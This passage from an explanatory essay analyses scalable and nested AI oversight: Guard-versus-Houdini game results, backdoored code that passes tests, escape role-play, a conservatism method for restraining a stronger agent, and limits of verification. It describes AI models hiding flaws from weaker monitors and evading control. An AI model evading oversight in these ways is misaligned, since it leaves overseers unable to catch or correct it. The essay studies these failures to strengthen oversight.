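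| Guard's advantage *e* | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| 200 | 15.1% | 18.4% | 16.4% | 13.5% |
| 400 | 36.0% | 49.5% | 49.9% | 47.4% |

With no advantage, the Guard loses more than half of its matches however small the gap, so extra steps only add losses. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in that case. With an advantage of 200 points, two steps are best. Dividing the gap therefore helps only when the Guard already has an advantage, and even then only up to a small number of steps.

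### Success rates in four games

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other. They fitted straight lines to the resulting ratings, then calculated the success rate of the best chain for a general gap of 400 points.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters has the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As five villagers, identify one hidden enemy | 13.5% |
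| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that the Houdini hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins.

The models' ratings show why some kinds of oversight might scale better than others. In Debate and Wargames, greater capability helped Guards but not Houdinis. In Mafia, it helped both, but Guards improved faster. In Backdoor Code, Guards started with an advantage, but Houdinis gained more from general ability. A Houdini had to alter a program so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong answer to one chosen input, without arousing the Guard's suspicion. More capable Houdinis were better programmers and produced working flaws more often, but those flaws were no harder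 for Guards to spot. A stronger model that also learned to hide its flaws better would presumably gain more.

The estimates go well beyond the data. The 14 models had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, so no two were 400 points apart, and all are much weaker than current models. Engels and colleagues extended their straight lines past this range, assuming that neither role's skill would level off. They tested only single steps, and the Houdinis misbehaved because their prompts told them to. Many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person, and role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. The percentages are useful mainly for comparing kinds of oversight and are a poor basis for predicting how often a real chain would fail.

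Multiplying the chances also assumes that the steps are independent. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) warns that AI supervisors may inherit the biases of the models they supervise, so that several fail together. In nested oversight, multiplying can understate the chain's chance of success when steps fail together. With a 200-point advantage and two steps, each step succeeds 43% of the time. If both steps always succeeded or failed together, the chain would also succeed 43% of the time, more than double the 18% in the table. If one step tended to fail where the other succeeded, the chain might never succeed. Errors that a Guard shares with the model it supervises also lower the chance of success at each step, and the games do not isolate this effect.

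A high success rate may also not be enough if the developer has to repeat the process. Engels and colleagues consider a case in which any single failure means a permanent loss of control. Even if each chain succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of no failures drops to 50% after 69 chains.

### A guarantee that depends on the labels

Later work offers a firmer guarantee for a different arrangement, in which weak overseers restrain a stronger agent while it works. In the method of Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the agent proposes several actions and scores each by its own preferences. The overseers score the same actions, and each action loses points according to how far their scores for it differ from their scores for a safe default, such as doing nothing. A weight *w* determines how much these differences count. After every action, the method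 updates the weight:

new *w* = *w* + *η*(loss − *α*)

In the simplest case, the loss is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 otherwise. The owner chooses the acceptable rate of harm, *α*, and *η* controls the size of the adjustments. If *α* is 5%, one harmful action raises the weight by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. While more than one action in twenty is harmful, the weight keeps rising until the agent falls back on the safe default. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below the target, even if the agent or its surroundings are adversarial. In tests on software tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent with harmful aims.

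The overseers don't need to understand everything the agent does, which is an advantage over the Guards in the games. But the method requires feedback after each action on whether harm occurred. If a judge supplies that feedback and misses half of the harmful actions, the method will hold the recorded rate of harm at 5% while the true rate is 10%.

There is little practical experience with any of these methods. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production.

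### What the last check must be able to do

The inspectors in Strulovici's chain are all equally skilled, and the chain fails because they gain by hiding or inventing findings. Engels and colleagues assume that a successfully overseen model is willing to report what it finds, and their chain fails because a Guard cannot recognise what a stronger model is doing. A real chain of AI auditors could fail in both ways, so the percentages from the games are too high if some Guards are also unwilling to report.

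The two chains also place the trusted member at opposite ends. In Strulovici's chain, an honest inspector helps everyone who comes before her, so the owner should put her last. She can miss some wrongdoing as long as she reports what she finds and the others expect her to. In nested oversight, the trusted model comes first and is the least capable. It must be honest and also good enough to win the first match, because every later Guard's trusted status depends on that result.

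A power plant owner who needs the electricity himself is a natural candidate for the last honest inspector. Strulovici recommends giving the people who supply information a material stake in the truth, and Hurwicz's voters have one because they suffer when officials fail them. But if the owner doesn't understand the system's work well enough to judge it, he meets Strulovici's requirement without being a competent first Guard.

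*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues more generally that supervisors' ability to verify will always run out. To verify everything that a fully general program might do, a supervisor must itself be a fully general program. No procedure can then determine in every case whether the supervisor will stay correct, and adding another supervisor only moves the problem up a level. This argument concerns all possible behaviour, but a final check on whether one particular outcome occurred can be much simpler than the system it tests.

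The owner of the power plant could disconnect it from the grid at a random hour and see whether it can still light the buildings next door. He would not need to understand turbines or rely on an inspector's report, and the system could not pass by reselling electricity from the grid. He would have no test this simple for an AI system that designs a new reactor.
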